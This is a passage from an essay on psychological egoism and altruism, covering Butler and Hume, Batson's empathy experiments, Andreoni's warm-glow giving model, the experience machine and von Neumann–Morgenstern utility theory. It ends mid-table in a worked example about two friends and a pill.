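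The model is too simple in one respect, because people can be pleased by merely believing they have got what they want. Dietz suggests that Al Gore may have been briefly happy in 2000 because he thought he had won the presidential election. If belief is enough, perhaps a man who wants only his own happiness can become happy by believing that he is. Dietz answers that a rational person believes something only on evidence that it is true whether or not he comes to believe it, and this man can have no such evidence. He is like a patient who knows that her pill is a placebo and will cure her only if she believes it will. But a man who also wants to run can go running, see that he is running, and be pleased. Dietz applies the full conclusion only to people who are rational, well informed and hedonistic throughout their lives. Real hedonists might find some pleasure through mistakes, or by remembering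 happier days before they became hedonists.

#### Pleasures that need no prior desire

All of this assumes that pleasure requires a desire for something else, which a hedonist can deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* offers pleasant surprises as counterexamples and adds that there is solid neuroscientific evidence against reducing pleasure to desire. If warm baths feel good to the man although he never wanted one, we can add a term b for such pleasures, so that W = b + 2s₀. If a bath makes b equal to 4, W is 6. He can now pursue pleasure by running more baths, which he wants only as a means to it.

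A man with no desire except self-love may also be busy avoiding pain, such as the pain of gout. *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism* (Stewart, 1992) mentions J. L. Mackie's question of why pleasure should depend on having particular passions if, as Butler admits, pain does not. Butler also says that self-love can set miserable people to work "to get rid of the causes of their misery".

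Someone who thinks that pleasure depends on desire can reply that the bather begins to want the warmth when he feels it, and that this new desire makes the warmth pleasant. Whether this is right depends on what pleasure is, which philosophers still dispute. Some think it is a kind of feeling, and others think it consists in an attitude such as desire. Unless pleasure does consist in such an attitude, an agent motivated only by self-love is at least possible.

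David Hume makes a more cautious claim than Butler's in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He says that without any appetite prior to self-love, we would have felt "few and slender pains or pleasures". This is easier to believe, and it fits the bather, who enjoys warm water but gets nothing from friendship, football or boats. Most people's pleasures are much more varied than his, which suggests that they want many external things. A hedonist can still say, as he said about the stone, that they came to want those things because they expected to enjoy them.

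### Can too much self-love defeat itself?

Butler makes a milder claim about most people, who have other desires as well as self-love. He thinks that "immoderate self-love" is bad for the person who has it, much as over-fondness for a child is bad for the child. A man who is always thinking about his own advantage will be anxious and miss pleasures that other people's minds are "free and open to". John Stuart Mill, who suffered a depression in his early twenties, came to a similar view: "Ask yourself whether you are happy and you cease to be so."

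Butler uses the point to defend benevolence. He compares a man devoted to winning honour with one equally devoted to the public good. If both succeed, they will enjoy it equally, but if both fail, the second will at least have the satisfaction of having tried to do good. Butler suspects that people see a special conflict between benevolence and self-interest because they confuse happiness with property. Giving money away leaves a person with less property, but many rich people could give away a good deal without enjoying their lives any less.

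Experiments give some support to the claim that pursuing happiness can backfire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schooler and colleagues asked some participants to try to increase their pleasure while listening to a melody, and others only to listen. Mauss and colleagues did something similar with a happy film clip. In both cases, trying to feel more pleasure was counterproductive. However, the experiments tested the effect of attending to one's own pleasure during a single experience, not of having pleasure as one's only aim in life.

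Other explanations of the paradox do not depend on attention. Dietz (2018) reports that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. They may expect too much from a higher income and worry too little about a longer commute. Michael Stocker argued that love and friendship are among the greatest sources of pleasure, and that a person who does everything for his own pleasure cannot have them, because he never acts for a friend's sake.

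Even if all of this is true, happiness could still be someone's only aim. An insomniac who wants only to fall asleep may keep himself awake by trying, but his failure does not show that he wants anything else. Similarly, if people wanted only their own happiness but pursued it badly, many of them would presumably be unhappy.

An egoist who learns about the paradox can also adapt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, points out that someone pursuing pleasure may have a reason to forget about it for a while. A woman might take up gardening, keep her attention on the roses all afternoon, and still want them only as a means to her own enjoyment. But perhaps she will enjoy the garden properly only if she cares about the roses for their own sake. In that case, acquiring that desire would make her happier, but egoism would no longer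 be true of her. She would be like the girl who began practising the piano for sweets and ended up loving the music.

### Hume on hidden motives

Stewart notes that Hume restated Butler's central argument without giving him credit. Hume did add a useful distinction between primary appetites and the desires that grow out of them. Hunger is a desire to eat. Eating when hungry is pleasant, and this pleasure can become the object of a further desire that is "secondary and interested". A man might eat his first oyster because he is hungry and order more the next week because he enjoyed it.

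Hume thinks that the passions for fame, power and vengeance work in the same way. "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise," he writes. He sees no difficulty in supposing that benevolence works this way too, so that we first want a friend to be happy and then also look forward to the pleasure of seeing it. He calls it a "malignant philosophy" that allows revenge a direct object but denies one to friendship. A consistent egoist can reply, as he can to Moran's similar complaint, that he denies that either has one.

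Hume argues that egoism is the more complicated theory, even though it explains everything people do with one terminal desire, so simplicity is not a reason to prefer it. Everyone has to accept appetites such as hunger, so benevolence is just one more item of a familiar kind. The egoist, however, must trace tenderness to calculations that people don't notice themselves making. Hume compares this to thinking that tiny wheels and springs, like those of a watch, could move a loaded wagon. He says that the less obvious explanation often turns out to be right in physics, but that the obvious one is probably right where the passions are concerned.

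He asks what interest of her own could motivate a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. He also describes a man who grieves for a friend he had supported as a patron. The man lost no benefit when his friend died, so his grief cannot be disguised regret for one.

These examples count heavily against an egoist who thinks that people always calculate their future advantage. They are weaker evidence against one who says that the mother could not bear to see her child suffer and nursed it to relieve her own distress, because that motive is self-interested but simple. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson later designed experiments to separate this motive from concern for the sufferer. Hume also admits that vanity often hides people's real motives from them, so the mother could have a selfish motive without feeling it.

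### Is maximising one's own satisfaction just common sense?

Korsgaard argues that "instrumental egoism" is incoherent. This is the view that every rational person must aim at her own welfare, whatever else she wants, because it is sensible to satisfy one's desires as fully as possible. Korsgaard is writing about what reason requires rather than what people actually want, but if she is right, having other desires doesn't automatically give someone a desire for her own overall satisfaction.

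Instrumental reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but it does not determine which ends they should have. The greatest total satisfaction of one's desires is a particular end, and pursuing it may require giving up something else one wants. Suppose a runner longs to finish a marathon on an injured knee, although she would satisfy more of her desires over the next few years by dropping out. She can use instrumental reason to work out how to finish and how to look after the knee, but not to establish that the total matters more than the race.

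An instrumental egoist may insist that the runner doesn't *really* want to finish, just as someone who has mistaken white vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass. Korsgaard replies that this is "not only false but hilarious" as psychology. An addict who knows what heroin is doing to him does want it. And if people could want only what they thought was good for them, nobody could be imprudent by her own standards. Telling the runner that she ought to see a doctor would merely be predicting that she will go once she understands the facts.

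The meaning of "satisfaction" is also unclear. If it means a pleasant awareness of having got what one wants, then maximising it can require strange choices. Korsgaard repeats a story John Rawls used to tell his classes, in which the devil offers a soldier a choice on the night before he leaves for war. Either his family will flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are flourishing. He will forget the conversation either way. The second option gives him more pleasant awareness, but a man who loves his family will choose the first. The good news would please him only because he cares how they really are, which Korsgaard takes to have been Butler's point.

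If satisfaction instead means actually getting what one wants, we need to know how much weight each desire gets, since nobody thinks we should simply count how many are satisfied. So we have to say what the strengths w₁ to wₙ in the model above measure. They cannot measure how much each desire contributes to the man's happiness, because that is what we were using the sum to work out. They might measure how good a reason he has to pursue each thing, including duty and friendship. But then the sum only represents what he has most reason to do, and nothing about that is egoistic.

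The remaining possibility is that they measure how intensely he feels each desire. Korsgaard agrees that this would be a form of egoism, but she denies that it is neutral about what is good, because it relies on a particular theory of happiness held by eighteenth-century British empiricists, including Hume. A person might have the aim this theory describes, but he could lack it and still pursue his other aims efficiently.

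### Discovery in a pill

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that taking them would be more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky, who wants the discovery as well as the joy, agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

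He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he wants the relief for its own sake, but it also lets him get on with his work, so one act can serve several ends. To reduce all his values to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the *only* consideration in every decision, not just that it always plays a part or is always the most important.

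An egoist could reply that the thought of living on pills makes Yudkowsky uncomfortable, and that he refuses them to avoid the discomfort. But the discomfort would be brief and the pleasure would last for years, so a competent pleasure-seeker ought to put up with it. Yudkowsky also says that he would not enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget having entered it. This is one man's report about an imaginary case, and people can be wrong about what they would choose. Still, an egoist would have to explain away the preference he describes.

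Everything Yudkowsky can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. He would not, for example, value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and a person enjoys it, so neither a pill that produced the enjoyment nor an unread proof would be enough. He lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among his terminal values and thinks none of them reduces to anything else. He treats whether they reduce as a separate question from whether one scale could measure every kind of happiness, and his argument allows him to weigh a discovery against a friendship when he has to choose.

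## What have experiments shown about people's ultimate motives?

The mother in Hume's example would have nursed her sick child whether she wanted it to recover or only wanted relief from her own distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* repeats a story from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives* in which Thomas Hobbes gives alms to a beggar and explains that this eased his own distress as well as the beggar's. He might also have wanted thanks, or wanted to avoid feeling guilty later, and nobody watching him give the money could have told which of these motives he had.

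Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare inferring a person's ultimate motive from a single act to solving one equation with two unknowns. They think people solve such problems all the time. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, a well-off colleague. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank now knows that she wanted to go to the concert, because she passed him over once she could go without him. An experimenter can test motives for helping in the same way, by letting some people get the supposed private benefit without helping anyone.

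Batson spent decades running experiments of this kind. He distinguished personal distress at another person's suffering, which is feeling anxious, upset or disturbed, from empathy, which he defined as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards the sufferer. His "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathy produces a terminal desire for the other person's good. The hypothesis allows for other sources of such desires, as Batson (2009) pointed out to critics who mentioned helpful children and chimpanzees.

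### Taking Elaine's electric shocks

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues tested Hobbes's explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the procedure. Each participant watched what she took to be live television of another student, Elaine, attempting a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actress and the broadcast was a recording. After two trials Elaine told an assistant that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the participant might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the participant whether she would.

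The experimenters varied two things. They told some participants that if they refused, they would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials, and told others they could leave. They also showed each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the participants, her answers closely resembled their own, and for the other half they were very different. Earlier research suggested that the similarity would make participants feel more empathy.

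If people help only to end their own distress, leaving does the job as well as helping does, and it doesn't hurt. Fewer people should therefore help when they can leave, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes people want Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving is no use to them, and those who feel a lot of it should help whether or not they can leave. The participants were 44 women studying introductory psychology, with eleven in each condition. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

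| | Elaine unlike the participant (low empathy) | Elaine like the participant (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Must keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Among participants who had little in common with Elaine, seven women in eleven helped when they could not leave, but only two in eleven (18%) helped when they could. Among those who resembled her, ten in eleven (91%) helped when they could leave, and nine in eleven (82%) when they could not. The difference between 91% and 82% is one woman, too few to show an effect, but the difference between 18% and 91% is eight women, which is hard to attribute to chance. In-Mind's *Altruism* says that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, with consistent results.

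In one experiment in the series, however, Batson and his colleagues told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. As they had expected, even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. This result counts against the view that empathy usually outweighs self-interest, but not against the claim that empathy produces a terminal desire, because a person may want Elaine's suffering to stop for its own sake and want even more not to be hurt. The result also fits Kavka's predominant egoism rather well, since he expected people to make small sacrifices for strangers and refuse large ones.

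### Guilt, praise and shared joy

An egoist who gives up Hobbes's explanation could suggest instead that people who feel empathy expect others to think especially badly of them if they don't help. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 by having students read notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective, then invited everyone to spend time with her. Some participants believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. For the others, sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires kept any refusal secret. High-empathy participants offered more time than low-empathy ones even when they could refuse in secret.

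A wish to avoid guilt is harder to rule out as a motive because people can still feel guilty after they leave. Batson's group reasoned that most people feel less guilty when they have a good excuse, so in three studies published in 1988 they gave some participants an excuse not to help. In one study, participants deciding whether to help a young woman saw a form showing that either five or only two of the previous seven people had pledged their time. In another, participants could work on a task that earned them tickets in a raffle for $30 or on one that spared somebody electric shocks. The experimenters told some of them that most people preferred the type of task that happened to earn raffle tickets, so that they could choose it without seeming selfish. In both studies, high-empathy participants helped about as much with an excuse as without one.

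In the remaining study, participants could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but only if they first passed a qualifying test. Some heard that most students passed and others that most failed. A person who only wants to avoid blame has less reason to try when the test is hard, since she can volunteer, fail and still have a clear conscience. Low-empathy participants did worse when they believed the test was hard. High-empathy participants did better, which suggests that they wanted to qualify.

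To test whether people help in order to feel proud of themselves, the experimenters led participants to expect an opportunity to save someone from shocks, then told some of them that the threat had already passed by chance. Anyone motivated by pride should have been disappointed, but high-empathy participants were as pleased when the other person escaped by luck as when they had rescued the person themselves.

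The same research group also measured what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help an orphaned student support her younger brother and sister. The researchers timed how long participants took to name the colours of words, since people are slower when a word is related to something they are thinking about. Among high-empathy participants, helping was associated with slower responses to words such as "needy" and "adopt", but not to "proud", "praise", "guilt" or "shame". This is weaker evidence than the mood study because people think about means as well as ends. An egoist would also expect helpers to have the student's troubles in mind, whatever they hoped to gain by helping.

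The mood study does not rule out another proposal, which Kyle Smith and colleagues made in 1989. They suggested that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief, which they can enjoy whoever brings it about. If so, they should lose interest in helping when they won't learn the outcome. Smith's original comparison favoured altruism, but a check showed that one of the experimental manipulations had failed, and a reanalysis favoured shared joy. Batson's group then told participants that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that the situation of a person in need had improved, and let them choose between hearing a second interview with that person and hearing one with somebody else. People seeking shared joy should choose the second interview more often as the odds improve. High-empathy participants were more likely than others to choose it, but their interest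 did not rise steadily with the odds. They might still have wanted to end their own suspense, and the study measured their choice of interview rather than whether they helped.

The longest dispute concerned sadness. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up, which other pleasant experiences could also do. In 1988, Mark Schaller and Cialdini tested this by promising some participants a mood-lifting experience whether or not they helped. They claimed some support for their view but admitted the evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two similar studies and found that high-empathy participants still helped. Batson and Shaw concluded that the sadness explanation was probably wrong, but added that "of course we may be the ones who are wrong".

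### What an egoist can say about Batson's results

The experiments generally test one selfish motive at a time, so an egoist might reply that people have several, and that when an experimenter removes one, the others still lead them to help. Batson denied in 2011 that any combination of the known egoistic explanations could account for all the results. If people helped partly to avoid guilt, giving them an excuse not to help should have reduced their helping at least a little, unless their other selfish motives were strong enough on their own. But experiments with a dozen people in each condition can easily miss a small reduction.

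In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder treat the dispute as one about terminal desires, as Batson does, but they are less satisfied with his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which two of them co-wrote, raises a problem for the Elaine experiment, which assumes that people expect to stop feeling bad once they have left. That may be true of someone who feels little for Elaine, but someone who feels a lot may expect to lie awake thinking about her, just as most people would if they walked away from their own mother in distress. Such a person would not expect leaving to bring relief, and might help purely for their own peace of mind.

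Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with more helping when participants expected to forget the victim. This answers the objection for situations like Batson's, in which the victim is a stranger, but the experiment would be much harder to run with a close relative, such as a participant's mother.

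Sealed envelopes also hide nothing from God, according to the encyclopedia entry. A participant who believes that God punishes people for ignoring those they pity has a selfish reason to help even in secret. Batson's group studied religion and helping, but apparently never tested this explanation against empathy. It should be testable, for example by checking whether the pattern holds among committed atheists. Until someone does this, Batson has not eliminated every egoistic explanation, which is the standard he set himself by quoting Sherlock Holmes on eliminating the impossible.

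A stranger objection is that empathy blurs the line between oneself and others. Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help because they feel "oneness" with the other person, not because of empathy itself. They measured oneness by asking participants to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and to say how far they would use the word "we". If helpers took the other person to be themselves, their help would be selfish, just as a woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself.

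But a person can feel close to her brother, and pick two circles that overlap almost completely, without believing that she is her brother. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that someone who believed she existed in two bodies would be deluded. The circles probably don't measure that belief, though it isn't clear what they do measure. Batson's group also reran the comparison after correcting what they saw as flaws in the method, and found that empathy did increase helping.

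A more serious doubt is whether the helpers were altruists, even if they were not egoists. They might have had a terminal desire to be fair, or to follow the rules about helping they grew up with. Batson wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence either way on whether people ever uphold a moral principle for its own sake. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggest that some helping comes from habit or inherited dispositions and serves no goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that Batson's experiments do not exclude these possibilities. None of them would show egoism to be true, however, since a man who helps Elaine because he wants to follow a rule still has an external desire.

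#### Replications

Most of Batson's samples were small, and many well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate since he began his research. William McAuliffe and colleagues therefore ran a larger, preregistered study in 2018, with 680 people recruited online. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. All the explanations above try to account for that link, so the study is stronger evidence that the link exists than that altruism explains it.

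Experimenters vary empathy by telling participants either to remain objective or to imagine the sufferer's feelings. In the same study, participants who received no instructions reported an average empathy of 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those told to remain objective still reported 5.07. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) then combined 177 results from 85 papers. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to remain objective lowered their empathy, but telling them to imagine the sufferer's feelings did not significantly raise it. So the high-empathy readers of Janet's notes were probably reacting much as they would have without instructions, while the low-empathy readers were holding back their empathy.

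Batson's comparisons still hold, because the two groups differed in how much empathy they felt. If anything, the finding makes his results apply more widely, since the condition thought to be special was close to the ordinary one. But what was ordinary in these experiments may not be ordinary elsewhere. McAuliffe and colleagues note that most participants were college students in North America or Western Europe, and that the classic experiments typically presented a single victim from the participants' own group. People often feel much less for large numbers of distant strangers.

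Very young children also help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an experimenter has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy to do it. Rewarding them seems to make them less likely to help later. Children that young probably don't help for the sake of their reputations, but adults may have praised them for helping before. Nobody has tested them with the range of experiments that Batson devised for students.

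### Giving money, and the warm glow

Economists have studied a related question by looking at what donors do when somebody else gives too. A man who wants a family to have enough to eat should be content for another person to feed them. A man who wants to be the one who feeds them should not. The economist James Andreoni put both motives into one model in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). A donor's utility is

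U(x, G, g),

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and g is her own gift. She is a pure altruist if she cares only about x and G. If she cares only about x and g, she gives for what Andreoni called the "warm glow" of giving. He called a donor who cares about all three an impure altruist.

Let w be the donor's income and R the amount other people give, so that x = w − g and G = R + g. Substituting for g gives x = w + R − G. A pure altruist therefore divides a fixed sum, w + R, between her own spending and the cause. Suppose the government taxes her by 10 and gives the 10 to the same cause. Then w falls by 10 and R rises by 10, so w + R is unchanged. She still wants the same total G, and gets it by cutting her gift by exactly 10, provided she was giving at least that much.

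For example, if w is 100, R is 20 and the pure altruist's utility is x multiplied by G, she does best by dividing the 120 equally. She gives 40, which leaves her with 60 and brings the total given to 60. After the tax she has 90 and others give 30, so she gives 30, and both amounts stay at 60. A donor who gives only for the warm glow, with a utility of x multiplied by g, ignores R and divides her own income equally. She gives 50 before the tax and 45 after it. Her gift falls only because she is poorer, and the cause receives 75 instead of 70.

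If a foundation gives the extra 10 and nobody pays a tax, the predictions change a little. The pure altruist now has 130 to divide, so she gives 35 to bring the total to 65. In effect, she has received 10 and spent half of it on herself. The warm-glow donor still gives 50.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie showed in *Why Do People Give?* (2017) that measuring once how much people cut their gifts when others give more isn't enough to tell which kind of donor they are. When others are giving little, an impure altruist is moved mostly by the need, so if they give more, she will cut her gift by nearly as much as a pure altruist would. When others are already giving a lot, the need is less pressing and warm glow is more of her reason for giving, so she will cut her gift by less.

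They therefore measured the reduction at a low and a high level of giving by others. They paired each participant with a child whose family's home had suffered a fire, so the participant could see exactly what the total meant for one person. Gifts fell by less when others were already giving a lot, as the impure model predicts. But the warm glow was weak, and concern for the total explained most of the giving.

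This is evidence against the common suspicion that donors mainly want to feel generous. It does not refute egoism, because a "pure altruist" in Andreoni's model may have selfish reasons for caring about G. If a donor gives to stop feeling upset about a child whose home has burned down, she will be just as relieved when a foundation pays, and her gifts will follow the pure altruist's formula exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists often call an action altruistic because of the agent's preferences, without asking whether those preferences are terminal. Batson's experiments address that question better, but they provide much less evidence about how people divide their money.

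### Would people plug into an experience machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and that this shows we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Like the devil's offer in Rawls's story, the machine separates pleasure from the things that usually bring it.

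When researchers ask, most people do refuse to enter the machine. They may refuse for a different reason, though, since people tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along and could either stay or go back to their real lives. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The share was 50% when he told them they were really rich artists living in Monaco, and 87% when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison.

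If people cared overwhelmingly about being in touch with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave, at least when the real life on offer was in Monaco. So the refusals that Nozick expected must come partly from attachment to the life one has. But attachment cannot explain why about half the students were willing to leave everything they knew for a life they had been told nothing about. Some may have thought that reality mattered, and others may have been curious or assumed that real life would be more fun.

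These answers about the experience machine are also responses to a hypothetical choice that nobody has ever faced. Even a firm preference for reality would count only against the view that people want nothing but pleasure. A woman who refuses the machine because she thinks a real life would be better for her, however it felt, is still thinking of her own welfare. Her refusal would be evidence against other forms of egoism only if she refused for someone else's sake, for example because her children need her.

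### Would evolution have made parents selfish?

The argument that egoism must be true because natural selection eliminates creatures that put others first rests on a confusion between two meanings of "altruism". Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces an organism's own expected number of descendants while increasing another's, which an organism can do without a mind. A mother who loves her children for their own sakes is usually increasing the number of her descendants, so she may be an altruist in the psychological sense without being one in the biological sense.

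Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that evolution gives a reason to expect psychological altruism. Offspring that need care will die without it, so natural selection should favour parents who provide it reliably. A purely selfish parent would have to notice that her child is in distress, feel pain because of it, and believe that helping the child is the best way to stop the pain. An altruistic parent would need only to notice the distress and want it to end. A parent with both kinds of motive could still act on one if the other failed. Since the selfish route can fail at more points, Sober and Wilson concluded that selection would probably have produced parents with altruistic motives, either alone or alongside selfish ones.

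The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaknesses in this argument. Natural selection doesn't always provide backups, since people have only one liver. Important behaviour has also often evolved to depend on feelings. People run from danger because they are afraid, and do not seem to need a separate, unemotional desire to run. Bodily injury doesn't always hurt, yet pain evidently protects us well enough.

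The number of steps also matters less than the strength of the desire at the end of them. If each of the selfish parent's three steps works nine times in ten, she will help her child about 73% of the time. The altruistic parent's single step also works nine times in ten, but if her desire is so mild that half the time she would rather go back to sleep, she will help only 45% of the time. Sober and Wilson would need an estimate of how strong each motive was in our ancestors, and nobody has one. Stephen Stich published a critique of their argument in 2007, and Armin Schulz replied to it in 2011.

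## What does a utility function say about why an agent acts?

Economists first used "utility" to mean something a person feels, so a formula for a person's utility was also a theory of her motives. For most of the last century, they have used it to mean only a set of numbers that ranks options by her preferences. A utility function in this sense can correctly describe everything she chooses without showing why she chooses it. For example, Andreoni's formula for a pure altruist also fits a donor who only wants to stop feeling upset.

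### From happiness to preference

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi traces the concept of utility to utilitarian thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. He says they could not do much economics with it because they lacked the idea of marginal utility, the extra utility that one more unit of a good brings. William Stanley Jevons was among the first to state the idea clearly, in 1871. A household's tenth loaf of bread adds less utility than its first, so a sensible buyer stops buying bread when the next penny would bring more utility spent on something else.

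For Jevons, utility measured the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's life, and people bought things to be as happy as possible. He thus held that people rank their options consistently, that they have a single aim, and that this aim is their own welfare.

Later economists, starting with Vilfredo Pareto and above all John Hicks in 1939, kept only the ranking. They explained what people buy by their preferences, and treated the utility function as a convenient way to write those preferences down. For the woman who preferred her brother's cure to a clean stream, and the stream to a politician's defeat, we can assign utilities of 100, 3 and 1 or of 10, 7 and 2. We would predict the same choices from either set when she knows what she is getting. Harsanyi remarks that economists could, with some inconvenience, drop the word "utility" and talk only about preferences.

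Harsanyi gives two reasons why economists stopped defining utility as happiness and began defining it by preferences. They wanted to drop an outdated psychology of pleasure, and they thought they could observe preferences in people's choices, whereas happiness is known only by introspection. Harsanyi accepts the first reason because, as Butler would have recognised, pleasure can depend on a desire we already have. A fan enjoys his team's victory because he already wanted it. Harsanyi has doubts about the second reason. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for drug B, wrongly believing that it works better than drug A. His request shows his actual preference, which is for B, but not his "informed preference", the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, which is for A.

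In welfare economics and ethics, Harsanyi wants utility to represent informed preferences, which he also takes to define a person's true interests. That makes utility a measure of welfare again. This gives a sensible result for Ron, but it is open to Overvold's objection because it implies that a well-informed soldier who falls on a grenade serves his own true interests. An economist who reports that a person's utility has gone up may mean that the person feels happier, has got what they would choose, or has got what they would choose if they knew more.

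### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The numbers 10, 7 and 2 rank the outcomes in the same order as 100, 3 and 1, but the two sets imply different choices once the woman has to take risks. Suppose she can have either the stream or an even chance of the cure or the politician's defeat. With 10, 7 and 2, the gamble averages 6, below the stream's 7, so she prefers the stream. With 100, 3 and 1, the gamble averages 50.5, above the stream's 3, so she prefers the gamble. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for averages of this kind to represent them.

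Their theorem is about lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and getting something for certain counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Let L, M and N be lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that she likes it more, and L ∼ M that she likes them equally. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

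1. Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is some probability p between 0 and 1 at which M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. For every N, and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

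Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that

L ≽ M if and only if p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ),

where L gives the outcomes x₁ to xₙ the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and M gives them the probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Each sum is the lottery's expected utility. (Philosophers dispute whether a reasonable person's preferences have to be complete or continuous.)

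One can build the function by asking the agent questions. Give the brother's cure a utility of 1 and the politician's defeat a utility of 0. Then offer the woman a choice between the stream for certain and a gamble, with probability p of the cure and otherwise the defeat. At p = 0.5 she takes the stream, and at p = 0.8 she takes the gamble. Suppose that after some adjustment she finds she doesn't mind which she gets when p is 0.625. Then

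u(stream) = 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.625.

The stream's utility is the chance of the cure that she would accept in exchange for it, which is 0.625. By independence, we can replace the stream with a 62.5% chance of the cure (and the defeat otherwise) wherever the stream appears as a prize, so every lottery over the three outcomes is worth some particular chance of the cure to her. For example, a coin toss between the stream and the defeat is worth half of 0.625, or a 31.25% chance of the cure. She should therefore give up the coin toss for a 35% chance of the cure (with the defeat otherwise). If she refuses, no utility function over these three outcomes fits her preferences.

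The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply each number by 8 and add 2, we get 10, 7 and 2 again, which predict the same choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a function v represents the same preferences under risk as u if and only if v = au + b, where a is greater than zero. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example.

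The woman therefore does not want the cure "five times as much" as the defeat, although 10 is five times 2, because on the other scale the defeat has a utility of 0. The ratio between gaps does stay the same. On both scales, the gap between the stream and the cure is 0.6 of the gap between the defeat and the stream. The theorem also provides no way to compare her numbers with another person's, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

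Even the gaps between the numbers may not measure how much she cares. They are inferred from her choices between gambles, so they also reflect her attitude to risk. Two women might care equally about the stream, but the more cautious one would demand better odds before giving it up for a gamble, so the stream would get a higher number on her scale.

### A sick friend and a pill

The theorem allows the outcomes x₁ to xₙ to be anything, including sums of money, clean streams or feelings of relief. How we describe them determines whether we can use a utility function to distinguish one motive from another.

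Suppose Ruth and Owen have a friend who is seriously ill. Ruth wants him to recover, while Owen only wants to stop being distressed about him. A £500 treatment would cure the friend, and each of them would rather pay for it than leave him ill. If we describe the outcomes by the friend's health and the money spent, the same utility function fits both people, with 1 for "cured, £500 spent" and 0 for "ill, nothing spent".

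Now somebody offers each of them, as an alternative to the treatment, a free pill that will permanently remove their distress and do nothing for the friend. Ruth pays for the treatment. Owen takes the pill and keeps his £500. On our description of the outcomes he has become inconsistent, because the pill leads to "ill, nothing spent", which he had ranked below paying. To make sense of his choices we have to include his feelings. Leaving the money aside, the utilities might be:

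| Outcome | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Friend cured, agent calm | 1 | 1 |
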